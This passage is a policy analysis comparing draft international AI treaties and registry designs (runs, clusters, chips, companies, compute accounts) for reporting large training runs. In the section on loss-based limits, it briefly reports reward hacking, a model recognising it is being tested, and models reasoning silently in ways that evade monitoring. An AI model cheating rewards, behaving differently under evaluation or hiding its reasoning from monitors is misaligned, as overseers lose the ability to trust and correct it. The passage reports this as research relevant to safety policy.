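A state would have to report a particular developer only if it suspected them of developing a highly dangerous system. It would then have to tell the United Nations Security Council and investigate credible threats. An ordinary run by a company that nobody suspects would therefore leave no international record. The procedure would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, because both can veto Council resolutions.

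*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti and Wasil, helps explain the emphasis on hardware. They point out that advanced AI needs very large numbers of chips and that only a few data centres are powerful enough, which makes a cap practical to monitor. They propose that the United States and Britain adopt national caps first. A treaty would then require its members to demonstrate compliance to an international organisation.

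The main criticism of a compute cap is that better algorithms let developers build more capable models under the same limit. Miotti accepts this, and under Article III states would meet at least once a year to revise the thresholds. Scher and colleagues argue that lowering the thresholds would eventually stop working. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that pace, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^22 within four years to have the same effect.

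### Declarations to a new agency

A much fuller text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A council of 15 states would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten would be elected.

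Article IV would require states to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. States would also have to declare every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, whether the state or a company in its territory conducts it.

Merrow's government would therefore have to send the agency all the code for the smaller run and an estimate of its FLOP, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, which is twice as long as the run would take, Merrow could begin. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, although the government could appeal against excessive delay.

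Once training started, the agency could monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. If staff saw worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause, either for Merrow alone or for a whole class of runs. It would also approve some small changes in advance, so engineers could adjust the run without waiting for another decision.

The agency would have to keep the declaration confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every member enough information to judge the case. This protects Merrow's trade secrets. But another state that had spotted unusual activity at Merrow's data centre could not compare its satellite images with the declaration. That state would have to give its evidence to the agency and trust the staff to make the comparison, which intelligence services may be reluctant to do.

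A state that suspected a rival of hiding a run could demand an explanation, and the rival would have five days to give one. If the council found a violation by majority vote, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would allow individual states to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

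The draft presumes that unauthorised development "in violation of the limits" in Article IV is aimed at superintelligence. Those limits certainly include the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, but it is unclear whether they also include the duty to declare. If they do, a government whose officials overlooked Merrow's smaller run could be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The treaty should explicitly rule out that reading.

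The drafters accept that governments may prefer to start with milder steps and keep the option of a ban for later. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time to act. That reasoning will persuade only people who share their view of the danger. The drafters also say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses.

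### The agreement led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an agreement that shares much of this text but gives control to the two leading AI powers. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would receive the declarations. Other countries could join the agreement but would have to negotiate for a seat on the council.

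The thresholds are the same as in the book's draft, and Scher and colleagues explain how they chose them:

- **10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins.** Models of this size had so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach it by accident.
- **10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training.** Between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them openly, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could prevent large modifications.
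- **10^24 FLOP, the limit for any run.** This is slightly below the compute used for strong models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The margin allows for better algorithms.

Their rule for counting FLOP avoids the problem in Miotti's treaty. It uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a company cannot reduce its total by changing the number format. But the limits apply to each run, with no rule for adding runs together. A company might train one model in a hundred stages of just under 10^22 FLOP each and argue that none needs a declaration. Counting a model's cumulative compute would close that gap.

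For the smaller run, Merrow's government would have to supply all the training data as well as the code. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing, and silence would no longer count as approval. The inspectors would also check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, so Merrow could not try a training technique it had invented. If Merrow were French, it would have to show its code and data to officials from two foreign governments.

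The confidentiality rule in Scher and colleagues' draft is almost the reverse of the one in the book's draft. The technical body must pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, unfiltered, so that each can check compliance independently. Inspectors may not take data out of the training facility, and the technical body must protect commercial secrets, but Scher and colleagues concede that verification could still leak sensitive information. Their rule is better for detecting false declarations, because the two states with the most to fear from each other could compare the entries with their own intelligence. Other countries have less reason to like it, since they would have no equivalent right to see the records.

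Enforcement against the two leading states is the weakest part of the MIRI agreement. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both council members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other state would then have only its own intelligence and its right to take Protective Actions, which the council would review only afterwards. Under the book's draft, by contrast, a majority of the 15-member council could order an inspection in either country.

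### A register of clusters

Both drafts also require states to register computer clusters. Within 120 days, each state would list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold that three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed. The list would give the location, type and number of each cluster's chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days. They could not split up a cluster to avoid registering it, and a broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body had certified its destruction.

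The cluster register supports the declarations of runs by showing inspectors where a large run could happen. However, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and good utilisation. A company could therefore use chips that nobody has to register, even though its government must declare the run. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take the same chips two years, so the gap mainly affects small runs.

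The 120-day deadline may be too short, judging by the agreement's own timetable. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding the smallest could take two years. A government could therefore submit an incomplete register in good faith, and the text has no separate procedure for correcting honest omissions.

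Better algorithms would also make the cluster threshold obsolete. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the threshold would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about a fifth of one H100 within four years. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, puts most home computers at between a tenth and a third of an H100, so the register would eventually have to include machines in people's homes. This is one reason the agreement restricts research on more efficient training, which its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea.

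Operators may also have to declare what their registered chips are doing. The technical body could then rerun some of that work to check the declaration. Military and intelligence data centres could face less intrusive checks. This may make the agreement easier to accept, but it leaves more uncertainty about the sites that rivals worry about most.

A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its registered clusters. This would give a cautious government a reason to leave some chips off the register. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Scher and colleagues defend high barriers to leaving because one country's departure could lead others to join it in a race to superintelligence.

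### Replies to critics and a more gradual path

The most common criticism of the MIRI agreement is that governments will not sign it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign in 2025. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or near miss. History offers some support for this. But even if both governments were alarmed, they would still need verification to trust each other's declarations, and much of the necessary technology is at an early stage.

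Critics also worry that an authoritarian government could misuse a system that monitors training runs and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. They mainly argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off will find that argument less convincing.

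They reject a purely voluntary system for chips because each side would assume the other was hiding some. Even so, their hypothetical path to the agreement begins with limited, mostly voluntary disclosure. At the second of its six stages, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would describe each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and give the locations and capacities of data centres, but leave out model parameters and algorithms. The two governments would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above an agreed threshold. Other countries could then voluntarily report how many large models and data centres they have, using a standard format.

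This kind of advance notice would suit Merrow's original run, because the company could go ahead once its government had notified the other side. Scher and colleagues do not define how large a "major" run is or set a penalty for failing to report one. The 2026 summary keeps this step and the agreement's thresholds. The full agreement also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, and its abstract still acknowledges the lack of political will. Finke's 2026 paper examines how a cap like this one should end but does not add a duty to declare runs.

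### Milder proposals and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would treat Merrow's smaller run in different ways. A treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge would allow runs above 10^23 FLOP only in a joint international laboratory, so Merrow could not carry out this run. The campaign group PauseAI sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but its rules could still cover the run because of the model's number of parameters, or if Merrow expected the model to be more capable than GPT-4. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and would have an international body certify national rules.

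José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas would postpone such details. They favour a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and later negotiate protocols that make them specific. A registry could begin with a general duty to declare large runs, and a later protocol could set thresholds and forms. Because that protocol might never be agreed, Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them. Other researchers doubt that states will agree to any treaty soon and would rely on voluntary declarations and shared norms.

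Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let companies continue large training runs if they passed certain checks. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. Public evaluators would test each model above the threshold during development, and accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models.

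The treaty's most specific reporting duty is for cloud providers, which would tell "a designated authority", national or international, how much compute their customers use. This would work well if Merrow rented its chips, because the authority would not have to rely on Merrow's own account. If Merrow owned its data centre, there would be no cloud provider to file the report. The safety institute would need to know about the run to test the model, so the treaty seems to depend on the developer giving some notice, but it doesn't explicitly require the developer to do so.

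The treaty relies heavily on tests that cannot yet show a model to be safe. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this and quote the UK's AI Security Institute making the same point. They propose combining the tests with company audits, which are well established in other dangerous industries, and improving the tests over time. This is reasonable for a system of oversight, but it gives less reassurance to a state that must decide whether to accept a rival's conclusion that a model is safe.

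### The drafts compared

The main terms of the four drafts are as follows.

| Draft | Declaring party | Recipient | Unit | Threshold | Confidentiality | If a declaration is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | State | International authorities, still to be negotiated | AI hardware | "Large concentrations", with no figure | No rule | Consultation between states; no set penalty |
| If Anyone Builds It | State, including for its companies | International Superintelligence Agency | Training runs and clusters | 10^22 FLOP for runs; above 16 H100-equivalents for clusters | Agency keeps run details secret unless it finds a violation | Majority of council can require monitoring or loss of chips, or call for sanctions; force possible as a last resort |
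| Scher and colleagues | State, including for its companies | Coalition Technical Body | Training runs and clusters | 10^22 FLOP for runs; above 16 H100-equivalents for clusters | United States and China receive everything | Same measures, but the United States and China must both agree; force possible as a last resort |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Cloud provider | "Designated authority" | Customers' compute use | No figure for these reports | No rule | No set penalty; states enforce the treaty |

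### How a prohibition changes the registry

A registry used only to gather information can include the largest training runs in the world. Merrow would report its run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP and continue training. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, reporting that run would mean admitting a violation, so Merrow would either cancel the run or hide it. The registry would contain only lawful runs, and officials would learn little from it about any model above the cap. They would mainly use it as a baseline for checking compliance.

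Small errors would also matter more, because two methods of estimating the same run's compute can differ by a factor of two. Whether a run used 6 × 10^23 or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP makes little difference to a registry that only collects information, but only the lower figure is legal under the cap. A careful company would probably stay well below the limit, and a treaty would need to specify which method to use.

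The recipient of a declaration also needs more information if it has to approve the run. A government that only wants to know what is happening needs just the developer's name, the dates, the location and the total FLOP, but an inspector deciding whether a run is permissible may need to see the code and data. Those are among a company's most valuable secrets, so a state could accept a registry that only collects information but refuse one that supports a ban.

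In a purely informative system, a late or missing entry caused by an official's forgetfulness is an administrative mistake, and a fine or a reminder may be enough. Under the two stricter drafts, other states might take the same omission as evidence of a secret project, with only five days for an explanation. A period for correcting honest mistakes would lower the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, provided it did not protect a state that had exceeded the cap or deliberately hidden a run.

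Governments may expect a registry that at first only collects information to turn into a prohibition later, as it would on MIRI's gradual path. If a state shares a list of data centres to build confidence, its rivals could later use the list to choose which sites to inspect or disable. That risk could lead states to withhold information from the start. Negotiators could reduce the worry by limiting how other members may use the entries and by requiring each state's consent before its earlier declarations are used for a new purpose.

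## What to register: models, training runs, computer clusters or companies

A registry can list finished models, training runs, compute clusters, individual chips or companies. The choice determines how early a government learns about a project, who must report it, and how often the registry misses projects or counts them twice. The national designs mostly register models, while the stricter draft treaties register runs and clusters.

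### Finished models

An entry for a finished model describes one fixed set of parameters. The developer knows all the facts by then, and once the model is on the market, outsiders can test it too.

A registry of models that requires entries only at release would miss systems a company is already using internally. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, gives the newest model's score as 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scored 179.4. Anthropic was already using the newer model internally, but the registry would have shown Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's most capable model. A failed run would never appear in such a registry, even if it used more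 compute than any successful one.

A registry of models could count the same training run more than once if a company releases several versions of a model. Suppose Merrow turns the result of its 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP run into a chat model, a coding model and a model for banks. Each entry would correctly give a training compute of about 10^26 FLOP, but adding them up would count the run three times. Officials could avoid that mistake if each entry named the run behind the model.

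### Training runs

An entry for a run gives the developer, dates, location and expected FLOP. It can exist before the model does, so it suits early warning. The developer's engineers know the plan for the run, and if the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also knows how many it is using and for how long.

It is harder to say where one run stops and another begins. Vladimir Nesov, replying on LessWrong to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably both continuing to pre-train existing models. Merrow could do the same by training a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, releasing it, and adding another 5 × 10^25 FLOP six months later. A rule based on cumulative compute would count the first stage in both entries. Each entry could therefore list the new compute and the running total separately, and officials would add up only the new compute.

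Models trained on text from other models cause a similar problem. A small model can acquire much of a large one's ability this way, with little compute of its own. A strict registry could add the large model's compute to the small one's total, but if ten small models learned from the same large model, its compute would be counted in all ten entries. Naming the large model in each entry instead would let officials see the connection without inflating the totals.

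A training run that involves several countries can be registered more than once or not at all. If a developer has its headquarters in one country and rents chips in two others, all three governments might declare the run, or each might leave it to the others. An agreement could make the developer's home state responsible for declaring the run and have the states hosting the chips confirm it under the same reference number.

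A list of runs also leaves out the rest of a company's research. Engineers try out ideas in thousands of small experiments before a large run, and all of these may fall below the threshold.

### Computer clusters

A cluster entry lists the number and type of chips at a site, their owner and operator, and how they are connected. The entry is created when the operator installs the chips, which may be months before anyone starts a large training run. More people know about a big data centre than about a run, including chip sellers, builders and electricity companies, and other governments can photograph it from space.

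Simple arithmetic shows what a cluster of a given size could do. If each H100 has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of it, the time for a run in seconds is

T = C / (N × 4 × 10^14)

where C is the run's total FLOP and N is the number of chips.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
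| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 16 chips. The time given here for 16 chips is longer than MIRI's estimate of about a week because MIRI assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic.

The same formula can turn a threshold for runs into one for clusters. To cover every cluster that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within 90 days, a government would need to register clusters of about 32,000 H100s or more. For 10^25 FLOP the figure is about 3,200, and for 10^24 about 320. A registry concerned only with the largest runs could therefore ignore the small clusters that universities and most businesses own, but a treaty that limits runs to 10^24 FLOP has to cover clusters of only a few hundred H100s.

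Officials can learn much less from hardware registration about how the largest clusters will be used. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete about 31 runs of 10^25 FLOP between two quarterly updates, or it could be used all quarter to answer customers' questions. Its registry entry would be the same in both cases. A notice period measured in weeks is also too long for such a cluster. Under the EU's two-week deadline, a company that settled its plans just before starting could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP more than a week before its notice was due.

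A registry may count a cluster more than once because several companies can have a claim to the same chips. If a landlord, a cloud provider and an AI developer each report the same 100,000 chips, the registry will show 300,000. A single identifier for each site would prevent that. A registry can also undercount when a company spreads its chips over several sites, each below the threshold, and trains one model across all of them. Companies should therefore report fast connections between sites, and the registry should add up the chips that a company can use together.

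Converting different chips into H100-equivalents introduces another uncertainty. Nesov notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the ratio for older chips is usually 2. A Rubin cluster would therefore count as 2.2 times as many H100s if the registry used 8-bit speeds instead of 16-bit ones. The agreement has to specify the number format, or two honest states could report very different figures for identical clusters.

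### Chips and their owners

A more detailed hardware register would have an entry for every advanced AI chip. The manufacturer would create the entry at the factory with a serial number. The buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, so that a seller couldn't report a chip as sold while keeping it. Owners would also report when they rented out, lost or destroyed chips.

Only a few companies make these chips, so they could supply most of the initial data. Serial numbers also make chips the easiest unit to count without duplication, provided that owners and renters have separate fields. Existing serial numbers would be enough to begin with, but a register could later require a secret key inside each chip, which would let an inspector confirm the chip's identity remotely and make forgery harder.

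The main weakness of a chip register is the large stock of chips that manufacturers sold before it existed. The register would also lose track of smuggled chips after their last honest owner. Some powerful chips are also used for video games and graphics. Tracking every private buyer would be intrusive and expensive, so the register would need an exemption for small purchases. Buyers could abuse this exemption by splitting a large purchase into small batches bought through different companies. To discourage this, the register could require buyers to name their ultimate owners. It could also collect a deposit on each new chip and repay it over several years to whoever keeps the entry up to date.

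Even with a perfect chip register, a government would know that Merrow controls 30,000 H100s, and perhaps where they are, but not whether Merrow is using them to train a model. The register would work best as a check on the cluster list, because a site with 30,000 chips should match 30,000 serial numbers.

### How well compute identifies the most capable models

A registry of runs depends on a threshold that picks out the important ones. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence on whether a compute threshold still does this. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training. A duty to report at 10^26 FLOP would therefore cover Merrow's fictional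 run but not most of the Claude models released that year.

Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out larger models, and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure may fit a few very large models, but it is at least ten times too high for most 2026 Claude models.

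Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has supported since June 2026, arguing that it would impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. A run of that size takes about 7 million H100-hours, or about $14 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A developer that can spend this much on the final run alone could probably afford the paperwork of registering it. The objection is stronger against a law that requires expensive audits at the same threshold.

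Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, because better algorithms have recently contributed more to capability than larger runs have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take a tenth of that in about 15 months.

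Other estimates are lower. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The table below shows how much compute would match a 10^26 FLOP run at each rate.

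| Time after setting the threshold | 1.9-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 4 years | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

The lowest rate is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. This is also a reason not to apply the sixfold figure to runs of every size. The correction becomes less certain as the threshold falls.

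An annual review would not be enough at the sixfold rate, because the threshold would be six times too high by the time officials met to change it. With quarterly reviews, it would be about 1.6 times too high. Negotiators could let a technical body lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, but each reduction would bring in more companies, many of them far from the frontier.

backslashN concludes that Anthropic's figures are very bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov's answer is that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. That means 32,000 H100s for three months, which is difficult to hide. So Kaplan's figures do more immediate damage to a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP than to a register of clusters.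 But two years of sixfold gains would reduce the requirement to 1,000 chips for 80 days, and a cluster register that began at 3,200 chips would miss them.

### Limits based on pre-training loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has suggested measuring what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, is the logarithm of perplexity. Developers can measure it after pre-training, before they teach the model to follow instructions or solve problems.

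Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects powerful new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data; *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. OpenAI's newest internal model had reached 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's figure had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. If that continued, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range two and a half to four months after the 0.732 result, in early 2027.

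A better pre-training method lowers a model's loss even if compute stays the same, so a loss threshold would not become outdated in the way a FLOP threshold does. But loss can be measured only once training is under way, so a registry would still need some other trigger for advance notice.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports using loss as a research tool but gives three reasons not to base a limit on it.

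The most convincing objection to a limit based on loss is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, at 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

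Kaplan also argues that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They might change how they end pre-training or add a second training objective, and reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so no one outside the company would notice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that can never output the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but may be extremely capable. They think competent auditors would catch such crude tricks, though it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

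Finally, a limit on pre-training could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would be less safe, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. There is also some evidence against his view, since models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

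An international registry would also need a common test. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token even if they predict the text equally well. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could easily assemble a shared data set, but someone would still have to run the test on each company's unreleased model.

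Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity useful even though it misses "at least half the picture". Larsen and colleagues would also support a loss limit as one part of a larger system, with an independent body to judge disputes. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These views suggest that a registry should record loss as one field in each entry, but should not use it alone to decide which models must be registered.

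### Companies

A registry of developers would not need to set the right threshold for models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their 2025 Carnegie paper, favour regulating large developers as companies for this reason. Each entry would name the company, its owners and subsidiaries, and the people responsible for safety and security. A company would have to register once it passed a test of size, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research. Accountants and tax authorities already hold much of the evidence needed to apply such a test.

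Registering companies would cover a small but capable model such as OpenAI's o1-mini, because OpenAI itself would be on the register. It would also cover models that a company keeps for internal use, and officials would not have to decide where one training run ends and the next begins. The register would have few enough entries for officials to know each company well.

A spending test would identify the companies at the frontier but would miss some developers who could reproduce their results later for much less money. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year and hardware prices stayed the same, work that cost $1 billion would cost about $28 million two years later. The test would also miss military laboratories, which may have no separate accounts, and people who modify open models.

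A company with laboratories in three countries might be on three national lists, and one that divided its research among several subsidiaries could keep each of them below the spending threshold. Registering the ultimate parent and adding up the whole group's spending would deal with both problems.

A list of companies matters because of the duties that come with being on it. The list alone does little to help a state check on a rival, because the names of the leading developers are already public and an entry that identifies Merrow as a large developer contains nothing to compare with a satellite image.

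### A company's whole compute account

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one such duty. Each AI company would account for all the compute it uses, including experiments and customer service as well as large training runs. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Research jobs also have a record of the code and data.
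2. It converts the total into a common unit such as H100-hours, sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. Another 2 per cent both serves customers and produces training data. The company uses 4 per cent for safeguards against misuse and 4 per cent for other research, and the remaining 7 per cent is idle.

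Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to look at this total instead of the largest run. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so more research compute leads to faster progress even if no single run gets bigger. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a company with constant staff that cut its research share from 64 to 19 per cent of the same total would progress about 42 per cent more slowly. Kaplan likewise calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, despite the low totals for individual Claude models.

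The account could also support other rules. In a blog version of the proposal, of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) point out that a company could obey almost any limit on some of its chips and break it on the rest. Officials can rule that out only if they know what all the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean also propose a cap on research that advances capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own successors, by a year. A registry could require the disclosures without imposing the cap.

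A published account would not identify individual runs. Suppose Merrow controls 60,000 H100s and uses half of them for its 100-day run. Each fortnight, it would disclose that at least 50 per cent of its compute went into advancing capabilities. An auditor with the job logs could tell whether that was one large run or hundreds of experiments, but readers could not. Percentages can also mislead if a company is growing. Merrow could double its chips and halve the research share while doing the same amount of research, so an international registry should also ask for totals in H100-hours.

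Dean and Larsen acknowledge that research that advances capabilities is hard to define, and that a company might misclassify it or do it on someone else's computers. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks. An audit with that error would show a company's overall direction but could not rule out a hidden run.

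Rented chips are the most likely source of double-counting, because the cloud provider and its customer could both report them. The simplest rule is for whoever decides what job runs on a chip to report its hours, and for the provider to report only the customer's name and total hours.

### Combining units

Each unit gives officials different information, as the following table shows.

| Unit | When an entry arises | Who holds the facts | What it misses | How double-counting happens |
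|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | After training, often at release | Developer | Internal models before release, failed runs | Several versions from one run |
| Training run | Before or during training | Developer, cloud provider | Experiments and runs below the threshold | Restarts, shared parent models, runs across borders |
| Compute cluster | When the operator installs the chips | Operator, chip sellers, electricity company | What the chips are doing | Landlord, provider and tenant all report |
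| Chip | At the factory | Manufacturer, then each owner | Older and smuggled chips, and all use | Owner and renter both report |
| Company | When it passes a size test | Company, tax authority | Cheap followers, military laboratories | Subsidiaries and several national lists |
| Compute account | Every reporting period | Company, auditor | Individual runs, hidden outside compute | Provider and customer both report |

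The most common combination is runs and clusters. Both of the stricter draft treaties use it, as did a rule that the United States proposed in 2024. A run entry records what a company did, but the company can leave it out. A cluster is harder to hide, and its size limits how much training it could have done, so inspectors can compare the declared runs with the available chip-hours. For this to work, the two lists need common reference numbers, and they should use the same number format for FLOP and H100-equivalents.

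Registering both companies and runs would address Kaplan's evidence more directly. A registry could require each large developer to report its five largest runs of the year, whatever their size, instead of asking every developer about runs above 10^26 FLOP. This rule could have covered most of the Claude models that fell below 10^26 in 2026, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete. A low FLOP threshold could apply to everyone else. Governments would still need the cluster list for their own military computing, where there may be no company to register.

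## How nuclear, chemical and space treaties collect data from companies

Whichever unit a registry uses, companies will hold most of the facts it needs, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Governments have dealt with versions of this problem for decades. Nuclear plants, chemical factories and satellite operators all supply data to international bodies, usually through a national office.

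### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and calls these checks safeguards. In June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, information moves in four steps:

1. Before a plant receives any nuclear material, its operator describes the design to the national authority, which passes the description to the IAEA.
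2. The operator records every receipt, shipment and loss of material and reports them to the national authority. In Japan, for example, this is the Nuclear Regulation Authority.
3. The authority sends the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month.
4. The operator measures all the material on site, usually once a year. Within 30 days, the authority sends the IAEA a list of what the operator found and a material balance report.

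The balance report compares the operator's books with the measurement:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

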